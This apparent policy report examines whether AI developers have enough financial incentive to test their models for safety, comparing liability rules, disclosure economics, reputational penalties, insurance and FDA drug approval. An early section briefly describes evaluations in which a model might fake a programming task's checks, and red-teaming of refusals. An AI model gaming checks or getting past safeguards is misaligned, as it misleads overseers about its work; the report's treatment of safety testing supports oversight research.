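# Do AI developers have enough reason to test their own systems for safety? A comparison with other industries

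## What internal safety evaluation is and when it pays a company to do it

Internal safety evaluation is the testing that an AI developer does on its own system to find dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or failed safeguards. It matters most at frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest current level of ability. Outside bodies test these models too, but they mostly rely on public products and public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits, reports that when a developer does give outsiders more access, it has a large say over the timing, scope and publication of their work. So most of what outsiders know about the dangers of the strongest systems comes from the companies that build and sell them.

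Other industries have long relied on companies to assess themselves. Drug makers and aircraft makers test their own products, and listed companies draw up their own accounts. In each case, regulators, courts, auditors or customers who can leave give the company a reason to look for bad news and to pass it on. People disagree about whether AI developers have enough of a reason. Optimists argue that a company with a dangerous product could lose customers and lawsuits, so it will look hard for problems. Pessimists answer that the company pays the full cost of testing and loses time to its rivals, but bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong. Both arguments depend on how large these effects are, and some simple arithmetic helps show which ones matter.

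### What developers test, and when

A test for dangerous abilities measures what a model can do when nothing stops it. The testers choose a harmful task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, switch off the model's refusals where they can, run the task many times and count the successes. They want an upper bound on the model's ability, which is hard to get because a model may fail either because the task is beyond it or because the testers gave it poor tools and too little time.

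Tests for harmful behaviour measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm. Testers build a situation with an incentive to misbehave, such as a programming task whose checks the model could fake, and count how often it misbehaves. Safeguard tests are closer to ordinary security work. People or other models play the attacker and try to get forbidden help past the product's refusals and filters. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover other risks too, including the theft of a model or of user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI or the facilitation of self-harm. These social effects may take weeks of real use to appear, so a test before release can easily miss them.

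The timing of a test affects a company's incentives. During training, researchers can test unfinished versions without delaying anything. Before release, they run the main set of tests on the final or nearly final model, and a bad result can delay the launch. By then the company's own staff may already be using the model for programming and research, and Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm without ever reaching an outside customer. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tied their deployment decisions in advance to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger precautions. A test result can therefore be expensive for these companies even if no outsider ever sees it.

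The public learns about this work mostly from two kinds of document, both written by the developer. Developers publish a system card (some companies say "model card") with a model. It consists largely of test results, and also describes the tests and the model's known limits. A risk report is a periodic document in which the developer makes an argument, open to dispute by readers, about how much danger its models pose and why it judges this acceptable. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information of this sort rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

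### Four decisions

Safety testing involves four separate decisions: whether to test, how thoroughly to test, whether to act on the results, and whether to tell anyone about them. An incentive can be strong for one decision and weak for another. If customers expect a system card, a company has good reason to run enough tests to fill one, but much less reason to run the tests most likely to embarrass it. Fear of lawsuits gives a company a reason to fix flaws it knows about, but can also give it a reason to avoid finding them.

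Of a company's decisions about testing, how hard to look for a problem is probably the most difficult for outsiders to see. When a company writes "We found no evidence of the behaviour" in a system card, readers can't tell whether it tested for two days or two months unless it also gives the hours spent.

### A worked sum

Suppose that a new model has a serious flaw with probability p, and that a test would find the flaw with probability q. If the flaw goes out into the world it does harm L. The company's liability share, s, is the part of that harm that the company itself ends up paying for. A fix costs r, the test costs c, and the delay costs the company d in lost sales. When the test finds a flaw, the company spends r and saves itself sL. Testing therefore pays the company if

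pq(sL − r) > c + d.

Society bears the whole of L, whoever pays for it. If the delay only moves sales to a rival, then d drops out, because the rival gains what the company loses. For society the test is worth doing if

pq(L − r) > c.

In an invented example, p is 0.1, q is 0.6 and, in millions of dollars, L is 2,000, r is 50, c is 10 and d is 30. If the company bears 20% of the harm, it has $400 million at stake, and a successful catch saves it $350 million after subtracting r. The chance of a catch is 6%, so the test saves the company $21 million on average but costs it $40 million, a net loss of $19 million. Society gains $117 million on average from the same test, or $107 million after subtracting c. The company breaks even only if it bears about 36% of the harm.

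Most of the obstacle is the delay. If the same test could run during training and hold nothing up, it would earn the company 11 at the same liability share, and the break-even share would fall to about 0.11. Competition does its damage through d, then, and cheaper tests alone would not help much: even a free test would lose the company 9 so long as it cost a month of sales. (If customers really go without during the delay, society loses something too, but on these numbers it still comes out 77 ahead.)

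Deciding whether to repair a flaw is different from deciding whether to test for one, because the company has already paid for the test and the delay. It now compares the 50 that the repair costs with the 400 that it saves, and would make the repair at any liability share above 0.025. Between 0.025 and 0.36, a company would fix a flaw it knew about but would not look for it. Evidence that a company repairs what it finds is therefore poor evidence that it looks hard enough. Some repairs cost more than they save. If the fix meant retraining the model at a cost of 500, the company would leave the flaw in place, and the test would be worth nothing to the company because the result could not change what it does.

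The same pattern applies on a smaller scale when a company decides how hard to look. Suppose another 10 million of effort would raise the chance of finding the flaw from 0.6 to 0.8. The company would not make that effort because it would gain only 7 million from it, although society would gain 39 million.

Written records give a company even less reason to test, because plaintiffs can obtain them and use them to show that it knew of a problem, as later happened with Meta's research on young users. If written findings add 200 in expected damages whenever a test finds a flaw, the loss from testing grows from 19 to 31 and the break-even share rises to about 0.46. The extra 200 discourages the company from testing and from recording what it finds, but it doesn't affect the decision to repair a flaw, because the document already exists by then.

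Steven Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* gives two reasons why the liability share falls below one: the victims may not sue, and the injurer may be unable to pay in full. Both apply to AI to some extent. A victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, and a company worth 500 billion dollars cannot pay for more than a quarter of a two-trillion-dollar catastrophe. However, a company can lose more than a court awards. The reputational penalty is the loss in its value after a failure beyond fines, damages and repair costs, and it is added to sL in the calculation. In the example, the company would break even with a reputational penalty of about 317 million dollars. Researchers use event studies of share prices to estimate whether real penalties are about that large.

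Premarket approval changes this calculation more than any of the factors above. Under such a rule, a company can't sell a product until a regulator has accepted the evidence of its safety, so without the test there is no revenue. If V is the profit from the release, a company in a free market expects V − 40 if it skips the test, where 40 is its expected liability, and V − 59 if it runs the test, where 59 is made up of 40 for the test and the delay, 3 for expected repairs, and 16 for flaws that the test misses. Under premarket approval, skipping the test yields nothing. With V at 500, the company gains 441 by testing, and it would still test if its liability were zero. But it only needs a test that the regulator will accept, and where a finding could cost it the whole of V, it has a reason to prefer a test that finds little, so someone else has to decide how thorough the test must be.

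This calculation leaves out several reasons to test. A test for dishonest behaviour often turns up faults that paying customers would also have disliked, and a set of tests, once built, also works for the next model. Many people at these companies also want the tests done regardless of the financial return. Nobody knows p or q in advance, either. The calculation can't settle whether any real developer tests too little, but it does show that a company can be careful, solvent and honest about repairs and still have a weak financial reason to look for faults.

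### Liability for what a company did not know

The liability share depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell short of the standard the court sets. According to Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005), negligence is the dominant rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities.

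The standard treatment of what these rules do to a company's wish to learn is Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise its results and build on them. In their version a company runs an activity that is either safe or dangerous and doesn't know which. If it stays ignorant it must choose one middling level of care, which is wasteful if the activity is safe and too low if it is dangerous. Information is worth whatever the company saves by matching its care to the danger. Under strict liability all the harm lands on the company, its saving equals society's saving, and so it learns exactly when it should. (In the worked sum, a liability share of one turns the loss of 19 into a gain of 77.)

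Under negligence, Shavell's answer depends on the version of the rule. Liability may depend only on the care the company took, or also on whether it chose to become informed. If a court asks only whether an AI developer acted reasonably given what it knew, ignorance protects the developer from liability. It loses that protection if the court treats the failure to test as itself a lack of care.

American law has a well-known formula for that second question. In a case about a barge that broke loose with no attendant aboard, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, times the gravity of the injury, L. According to Harvard University's *legal theory* page, a defendant is negligent under this formula if and only if B < PL. On the invented numbers, the burden of testing is 43 (the test, the delay and the expected repairs) and the harm it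 would avert is 120, so an untested release would be negligent. But a court would need rough estimates of p and q to reach that conclusion, and much of the evidence for them would have come from the test that the company did not run.

Louis Kaplow and Shavell, also in 1992, argued that negligence can produce too much learning rather than too little, because a company that meets the standard escapes liability altogether, and knowing how to meet it may be worth more to the company than to society. Their argument is a reason to be cautious about claiming that negligence always discourages testing. But it applies best where the standard is clear and a company can learn how to meet it, which does not describe AI very well yet.

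Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume that information about a company's own risk is free and find that a company with access to insurance may still refuse that information. A company that does not know its risk can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk, while one that investigates may learn that it is in the group that must pay more. The result depends on the company being risk-averse. A large developer with many diversified shareholders has less reason to be, and insurers who renew policies every year can raise the premium after a bad record, so the effect is probably modest at the biggest companies.

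### When silence counts as bad news

So far the company has had little reason to tell anyone what it found. An old argument in economics, known as "unraveling", holds that the market gives it a reason. The usual sources for the argument are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

Suppose five developers sell products with risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each knows its own number and can prove it. If all of them keep quiet, buyers assume the average, 3. The developers at 1 and 2 are safer than that, so they publish. Buyers now know that the silent ones average 4, so the developer at 3 publishes too. The remaining two average 4.5, so the developer at 4 publishes. Only the developer at 5 is still silent, and buyers can infer its risk from that. Buyers now know the risk of all five products,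 although no law required disclosure.

The argument works only if every buyer is sure that the seller has the information. Add five more developers that never tested and whose risks also average 3. The developers at 1, 2 and 3 still publish, but the silent group now averages about 3.4, because most of its members do not know their own risks. The developers at 4 and 5 would lose by publishing, so they stay silent and buyers underestimate their risks. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) identify this flaw in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, where companies with bad news can "ride on the coattails" of companies that do not know. A developer could escape suspicion by proving that it never tested, but Polinsky and Shavell assume, plausibly, that no private auditor could certify this. The problem is worse for AI because a developer can run a hundred tests and publish only sixty,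 and a reader who does not know about the other forty cannot tell that anything is missing.

Buyers also have to treat a company's silence as a bad sign, and many do not. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which a sender with private information could reveal it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A bank choosing an AI supplier is in a different position from a player in a laboratory game, and it will have experts. But buyers of AI lack such feedback where the failures in question are rare and severe. In the model in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, even a small fraction of customers who always assume that a product is safe raises the profits of safer and less safe products alike and weakens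 the incentive to disclose.

Unraveling also works only through buyers, who may not care much about a risk that falls on somebody else. For example, a model might help a stranger attack a hospital that was never a customer.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A law that requires companies to publish whatever they find can bring out bad news that the market does not, but it can also reduce how much companies learn. Earlier writers, including Shavell, had observed that a company has more reason to gather information when it need not disclose it, and Polinsky and Shavell work out what follows for product risks. In their model, each company makes a product with an unknown level of harm and can learn that level at a cost that varies from company to company. Customers bear the harm and buy less when they expect more of it. Mandatory disclosure gives companies less reason to test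 because they cannot keep a bad result quiet, as they could under voluntary disclosure.

A safety test can be worth much more to a company when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. Suppose that harm is either 2 or 6 with equal chances, and that a company earns (10 − h)² when customers expect harm h, a profit formula that follows from straight-line demand. With mandatory disclosure, an untested product has an expected harm of 4 and earns 36. A tested one earns 64 or 16, which averages 40, so the test is worth 4. Now suppose that disclosure is voluntary and half the companies test. The companies that disclose nothing are the untested half and the quarter with bad results. Their average harm is about 4.7, so each earns about 28. A company that tests earns 64 after a good result and 28 after a bad one, which averages 46. The test is therefore worth about 18, more than four times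 as much as under mandatory disclosure. It is worth more because a company can hide a bad result, and because customers' suspicion of silent companies reduces what an untested company earns.

Polinsky and Shavell's main result is that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information companies have, but voluntary disclosure leads them to gather more and so to reveal more good news. They also show that with linear demand, a company under mandatory disclosure captures exactly half of the social value of a test, so it would test too little even leaving aside harm to outsiders.

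Two of the model's assumptions limit how well it applies to AI. The first is that companies choose their level of care before they learn about the harm, so a test never leads to a repair. If companies could make repairs after testing, private testing would be more valuable, provided that they acted on what they found, because they could use bad results to reduce harm without disclosing them. The second assumption is that the state can find out whether a company holds information, by subpoena or testimony under oath if necessary. Where the state is bad at this, a duty to disclose may mainly lead companies to keep fewer records.

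The conflict between testing and disclosure disappears in two cases. Under strict liability with full compensation, customers don't need to know the risk, and the two disclosure regimes produce the same outcome in the basic model. Polinsky and Shavell add that if a government could perfectly regulate testing, it should also require disclosure. In practice, governments regulate testing only partially. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not to measure how toxic the smoke is. The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, as Dave and colleagues note. Regulators who write such rules have to specify which dangers companies must look for before anyone has found them.

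## What safety failures cost companies in share price, customers and insurance

In the invented example, a reputational penalty of about $317 million would have made the test worth its cost to the company. Anyone who thinks reputation alone makes companies careful is in effect claiming that real penalties are usually at least that large. Economists have measured such penalties for decades, mostly from share prices, and their results depend heavily on the kind of failure and who it harms.

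### How an event study works

An event study compares how a company's shares moved when bad news came out with how they would probably have moved without it. The researcher first uses some months of ordinary trading to estimate how the shares move with the market. Suppose they usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. On the day a newspaper reports a dangerous defect, the market rises 1% and the shares fall 3%. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return, or −4.2%. If the company was worth $10 billion before the report, the news cost its shareholders $420 million.

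The researcher then subtracts what the company will pay directly. If fines come to $60 million, damages to $90 million and repairs to $30 million, the remaining $240 million is the reputational penalty. This is investors' estimate of the profit the company will lose because customers, lenders and suppliers will deal with it less, or on worse terms.

The penalty is what remains of the fall in share value after the researcher subtracts other costs, so it includes any cost the researcher forgets, such as higher insurance premiums or tighter regulation. If the news leaked early, the study misses the part of the fall that happened before the measurement began. Shares also move every day for unrelated reasons, so a study can detect a small penalty only if it covers many failures.

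### Recalls, crashes, fraud and pollution

In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) applied the method to drug and car recalls, including 63 car recalls from 1975 to 1981. They estimated that a company's value fell by about twelve times the direct cost of a recall, which suggested that most of the loss was reputational. Rival manufacturers lost value too, perhaps because buyers and regulators began to doubt the whole industry. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls in a paper with the same title. After correcting problems in the data, they found little evidence that shareholders had suffered significant losses.

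Air crashes are a harder test, because the victims are the airline's own customers. *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) compared 34 crashes between 1964 and 1987 in which the pilot was at fault with 22 in which the airline was not to blame. After a pilot-error crash, the airline's shares fell about 1.6% more than expected in one day and 2.3% in two, a loss of $22 million to $31 million in 1990 dollars. Insurance covered most of the immediate costs. Mitchell and Maloney estimated that premiums later rose by about $10 million, which leaves perhaps $12 million to $21 million for damage to the airline's reputation. Shares in blameless airlines fell about half as much, and Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors penalise only the airlines at fault. However, the estimates for the blameless group are so imprecise that the two groups may not differ.

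Passengers seem to forget crashes quickly. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) found that a crash had almost no effect on an airline's traffic while the American government controlled fares and routes. For 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, after the controls ended, it estimated a total loss of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, and even that was barely distinguishable from chance. *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC-10 Crash* (Barnett, Menighetti and Prete, 1992) studied bookings on 14 routes after the 1989 crash. About one in three passengers who booked in the first two weeks avoided the DC-10, but within eight weeks its share of bookings was back to within 10% of the old level.

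The share price of the aircraft's manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, did not fall noticeably after the Sioux City crash. *Market Forces and Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1986) reports that the company had lost about 10% of its market value in the four days after a worse DC-10 crash in 1979, and roughly another 10% when the regulator grounded every DC-10. Investors may have been reacting to the regulator in 1979 as much as to any loss of trust. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, attribute the large movements in airline shares after accidents to short-term trading and conclude that these losses give airlines no direct motive to become safer.

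Accounting fraud leads to much larger losses. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 American enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation from 1978 to 2002. On average, a company lost 38% of its market value when news of the misconduct came out, or $380 million for a company worth $1 billion. About $93 million of this was the share price adjusting to corrected accounts, and about $33 million was the expected cost of fines and lawsuits. The remaining $253 million was due to lost reputation, and was more than 7.5 times the expected legal costs.

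That figure covers only companies that got caught. Karpoff and colleagues had no count of undetected frauds, but they roughly estimated the chance of detection at 40% to 80%, based on the number of companies that later corrected their accounts. A company pays a reputational penalty only when outsiders learn of the failure. A large penalty therefore discourages fraud, but it also gives a company that has already committed fraud a reason to keep quiet. A developer that discovers a flaw in a model already on sale has the same reason to keep quiet.

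Companies suffer almost no reputational penalty for pollution. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost market value after environmental violations, but by about as much as their legal penalties. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148 of them, and measured abnormal returns over the two days around the first press report. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with more recent violations. They found smaller falls in share price and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average.

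The contrast between fraud and pollution arises because deceived investors can charge a company more for capital and customers can stop buying, while people downstream of a factory often have no business with it to withdraw. In the fraud cases, the reputational loss was also larger for companies that relied more on implicit contracts, which are understandings that no court would enforce, such as a buyer's trust that quality will stay high.

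An airline loses only around 2% of its value after a crash that kills its customers, so harm to customers is not enough to bring a large penalty. People may learn little about the next flight from one crash, whereas investors learn from a fraud that the managers lied to them and could do so again. Customers and investors probably impose a large penalty when a failure changes what they expect from the company in future. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different industries and decades, but the finding on pollution held up in a replication, and it gives reason to doubt that reputation protects outsiders.

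### What AI failures have cost so far

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on AI, through an event study of 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures reduced company value, especially at small companies and in recent years. Accuracy failures cost the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This order fits the older pattern fairly well, because customers soon notice a wrong answer and care about it, while unfair treatment often falls on someone else, such as a job applicant. But a listed company that uses an AI service is in a different position from the developer that trained the model.

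*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a far larger average short-term abnormal loss, 21%. Its sample is five American financial companies, so a collapse in one company's share price could account for most of that average.

The best-known fall in an AI developer's share price came in February 2023, when Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after Google's new chatbot, Bard, gave a wrong answer in a promotional video, according to Reuters. Microsoft had just presented its own AI search engine, and investors were probably more worried about Google falling behind than about the error. Such a loss gives a company reason to check its advertisements, but also to release models faster.

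In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) tests whether investors demand a higher return for holding shares that are sensitive to news about AI risks. Shen sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 into seven types of risk. Only four types yielded a usable series of daily news, and failures of AI systems were not among them. Investors reliably demanded a higher return only for exposure to the misinformation series, whose peaks mostly coincided with news about AI laws and policy. This suggests that investors watch AI regulation, but it doesn't show that they ignore AI failures. They can spread the risk of a failure at one company by holding shares in many, so a costly failure need not raise the return they demand.

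Share prices would not settle the question even if every developer were publicly traded. For a company worth $500 billion, the $317 million penalty in the worked example is about 0.06% of its value. If its shares typically move 2% a day for unrelated reasons, a researcher would need around 4,000 comparable failures to detect an average penalty that small. The same arithmetic gives some support to people who trust reputation to motivate testing, because a 1.6% fall, like an airline's after a pilot-error crash, would cost such a company $8 billion and justify a great deal of testing.

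News about one AI company also moves the shares of others. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains that an industry index may reflect the news a researcher wants to study. If a developer's shares fall 5% after a failure and its rivals' fall 3% for the same reason, comparing the developer with its rivals will show a loss of only 2%.

OpenAI and Anthropic grew into very large companies under private ownership, so they had no daily share price to study (Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in 2026). Private ownership also changes the penalty for a scandal. Managers don't face a falling share price, and a few patient investors may be willing to wait the scandal out. But a developer that must keep raising billions of dollars depends on those investors, who can ask to see internal documents before they invest.

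AI developers have few rivals, which probably weakens the penalty for a safety failure. A customer who wants to leave needs another model of similar strength, and switching achieves little if every strong model has the same flaw. Where a good alternative exists, switching is often easier than it is for an airline with a fleet of DC-10s. A developer that delays a release also stands to lose market share to rivals, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns. That loss is fairly certain and immediate, while a reputational penalty comes later, if at all.

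Many AI failures probably never become public. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites counts of reported AI incidents that rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It treats these counts as severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons not to report incidents.

### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

Some AI failures hurt the buyer, who then has good reason to complain or leave. For example, a programming agent might delete a customer's files, or a model might invent figures in a report for a bank. Other failures hurt users who may pay little or nothing. S&P Global reports on lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged users to take their own lives.

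Misuse mostly hurts people who have no dealings with the developer. S&P Global describes another case, from 2024, in which a fraudster used a deepfake video call to impersonate a chief financial officer and tricked an employee of a Hong Kong-based company into transferring about $25 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent, and argues that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The theft of a powerful model, or its use in a large cyberattack, would also mainly harm outsiders.

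If pollution is a good guide, developers will pay for these harms mainly through courts and regulators. AI-related lawsuits rose by 137% from 2024 to 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). But most AI litigation so far has concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and claims by shareholders, and most of the dangers that frontier developers test for fall outside these areas.

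The argument that reputation encourages safety testing is strongest when the customers are businesses. They buy repeatedly, they can try a model on their own work before they sign, and many have regulators and clients of their own to satisfy. A developer whose model leaks a bank's data could lose that bank and others that hear of it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety documentation can be a competitive advantage for similar reasons. It cites research on nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good governance records can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. Written records can incriminate a company, but they can also help it if they show that it acted on what it knew.

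Business customers can also negotiate who pays for losses. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. When a developer makes such a promise to a customer, its liability share for the harms covered rises towards one, which gives it more reason to test for them. People who have no contract with the developer cannot negotiate this protection.

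All this gives developers a good reason to test for reliability, which only partly overlaps with safety. Testing whether an agent obeys its instructions protects the customer and may protect everyone else too. But a customer who wants to process invoices gains little from a test of whether the model could help somebody make a weapon, and the resulting safeguards may block some of that customer's legitimate requests. Brundage and colleagues add that customers, investors and insurers lack reliable ways to verify that promised safeguards exist. They want government procurement rules to require independent audits, especially for systems used in health and defence.

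There is little public evidence on how many customers leave after an AI safety failure, and total user numbers are a poor substitute. If a developer would have grown by 5% in a month and a scandal drives away 3% of its users, it still reports growth. A useful study would need to forecast what would have happened without the failure, using the kind of forecast Borenstein and Zimmerman had for airlines, and separate paying businesses from people who use a chatbot for free.

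### Insurers

Insurance could in principle protect outsiders where reputation does not. An insurer that has to pay for harm to outsiders has reason to estimate how likely that harm is, and it can charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. Airline insurers raised premiums after crashes, and the owners of American nuclear plants insure one another. But insurers can do this only if they can tell careful companies from careless ones, and in 2025 and 2026 many moved towards excluding AI from their policies instead.

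AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. The law firm Fenwick notes that in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced a generative-AI exclusion for commercial general liability policies. Those are the ordinary policies that pay when a business injures someone or damages their property.

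Insurance Journal describes three versions of the standard wording. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. A narrower version removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes cover for injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work. Berkley's own "absolute" exclusion goes further. It applies to policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of other people's money, and it excludes any use or development of AI, including a failure to notice that a third party's content came from AI.

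It's still unclear how many insurers use these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that she expected insurers to adopt them quickly, though some might prefer to cover AI for an extra premium. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market in which most insurers' policies did not mention AI, so claims could end in dispute. By November, the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

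A few insurers are starting to cover AI risk. Testudo, a specialist, recently launched a policy for generative-AI claims, which its chief executive described to S&P Global as a "fairly unique niche". Erin Kenneally, who has a commercial interest because her company aims to give insurers the evidence to price AI risk, says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents, according to an accompanying figure in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). This suggests why a company's AI risk is hard to price, because an insurer that relies on its usual cybersecurity checklist would learn little about it.

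Most of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI, and they affect developers only indirectly. A business without cover has more reason to demand an indemnity or proof of reliability from the developer. But liability insurance pays other people's claims against the business, so an exclusion can leave an injured outsider with a claim that the business can't pay.

Several proposals would bring insurers back. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues that a healthy insurance market would speed up the use of AI, and proposes four government measures to build one. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues for rewarding companies that manage AI risks well. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, and to require frontier developers that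 sell to the state to hold insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

More insurance would not necessarily lead to more testing. A large developer without cover pays for its own failures, which gives it a reason to look for them. An insurer that pays without checking removes that reason. Insurance helps most if the insurer requires good tests and can judge the results, which would take much of the inside access that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have.

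Anthropic's prospectus gives some idea of how much financial risk a developer already bears itself. Sellers reports that the company's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, that the cost of insuring its directors and officers is rising, and that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Authors and publishers got the settlement by going to court. But once a disaster uses up everything the company and its insurers have, a disaster ten times worse would cost the company nothing extra.

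## Medicines: companies must test in order to sell

Premarket approval applies before a product's first sale, while lawsuits and lost customers penalize a company after the product has done harm. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces premarket approval for new medicines, and the requirements have been demanding since 1962.

### How approval works

A 1938 law required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress also required them to show that the drug works. This evidence must come from well-controlled studies, usually trials that randomly assign patients to the drug, a placebo (a dummy treatment) or an existing medicine.

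A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and in animals, then sends the FDA a plan for trials in people. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or another treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and the FDA bases its approval decision mainly on these trials. Phase 4 trials come after approval.

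The company runs and pays for these trials itself. It chooses the patients, dose, comparison treatment and length of the trial, and often hires a contractor to do the work. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, points out that many other people also have a say, including ethics committees, independent safety boards and the doctors who recruit patients.

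The FDA has far better access to a company's trial results than any outsider has to an AI developer's test results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) explain in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* that a company seeking approval must report every phase 2 and phase 3 trial. Before each trial starts, the FDA also receives its protocol, which states what the researchers will measure. The company therefore can't hide a failed trial from the FDA or replace a disappointing outcome with a better one.

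The FDA needs to see every trial because a company that could choose which ones to submit would have a better chance of getting a useless drug approved. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials before approving a drug. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug beats a placebo by luck in about one trial in 40, so if the company ran only two trials, the drug would succeed in both about once in 1,600 attempts. If the company could run seven trials and submit only the best two, a useless drug would get through about once in 83 attempts.

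As in the invented example, a drug maker must test its product to get approval. It still has a lot of freedom over what the trial measures, how long the trial lasts, and what the company tells doctors and patients.

### What the FDA saw and what doctors read

Doctors mostly learn about drugs from journals, and few read the FDA's files. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues compared the two sources for 12 antidepressants. They found 74 trials in the FDA's files, with 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles. *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a critical review of the evidence, recounts that the FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive and that all but one of those were published. Of the 36 trials with negative or doubtful results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that suggested success, and three were published in line with the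 FDA's judgment. A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 successes in 51 trials (94%), while the FDA had seen 38 in 74 (51%).

The published results also made the drugs look more effective. Researchers measure an antidepressant's benefit as the gap in average improvement between the drug and placebo groups, divided by the usual spread among patients. By this measure, the 12 drugs scored 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The exaggeration varied by drug. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, using the FDA's data instead of the published data reduced the apparent effect by 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) and by 41% for nefazodone.

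The 2022 paper repeated the comparison using 30 trials, with 13,747 patients, of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals published all of them. Of the other 15, journals published seven (47%) with the disappointing results stated plainly, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The average exaggeration fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

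Five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone, which had succeeded in two of its seven trials. Its effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's data. The FDA had all seven results when it approved the drug, but a doctor searching the journals would have found only the two successes.

The company published two failed trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, in a subtler way. It combined them in one article and changed its planned method for handling patients who had dropped out. The combined result was then statistically significant, which it would not have been under the original plan. The article gave the separate, non-significant results on the fifth page of its results section. A reader could have caught the change of method only by comparing the article with the protocol.

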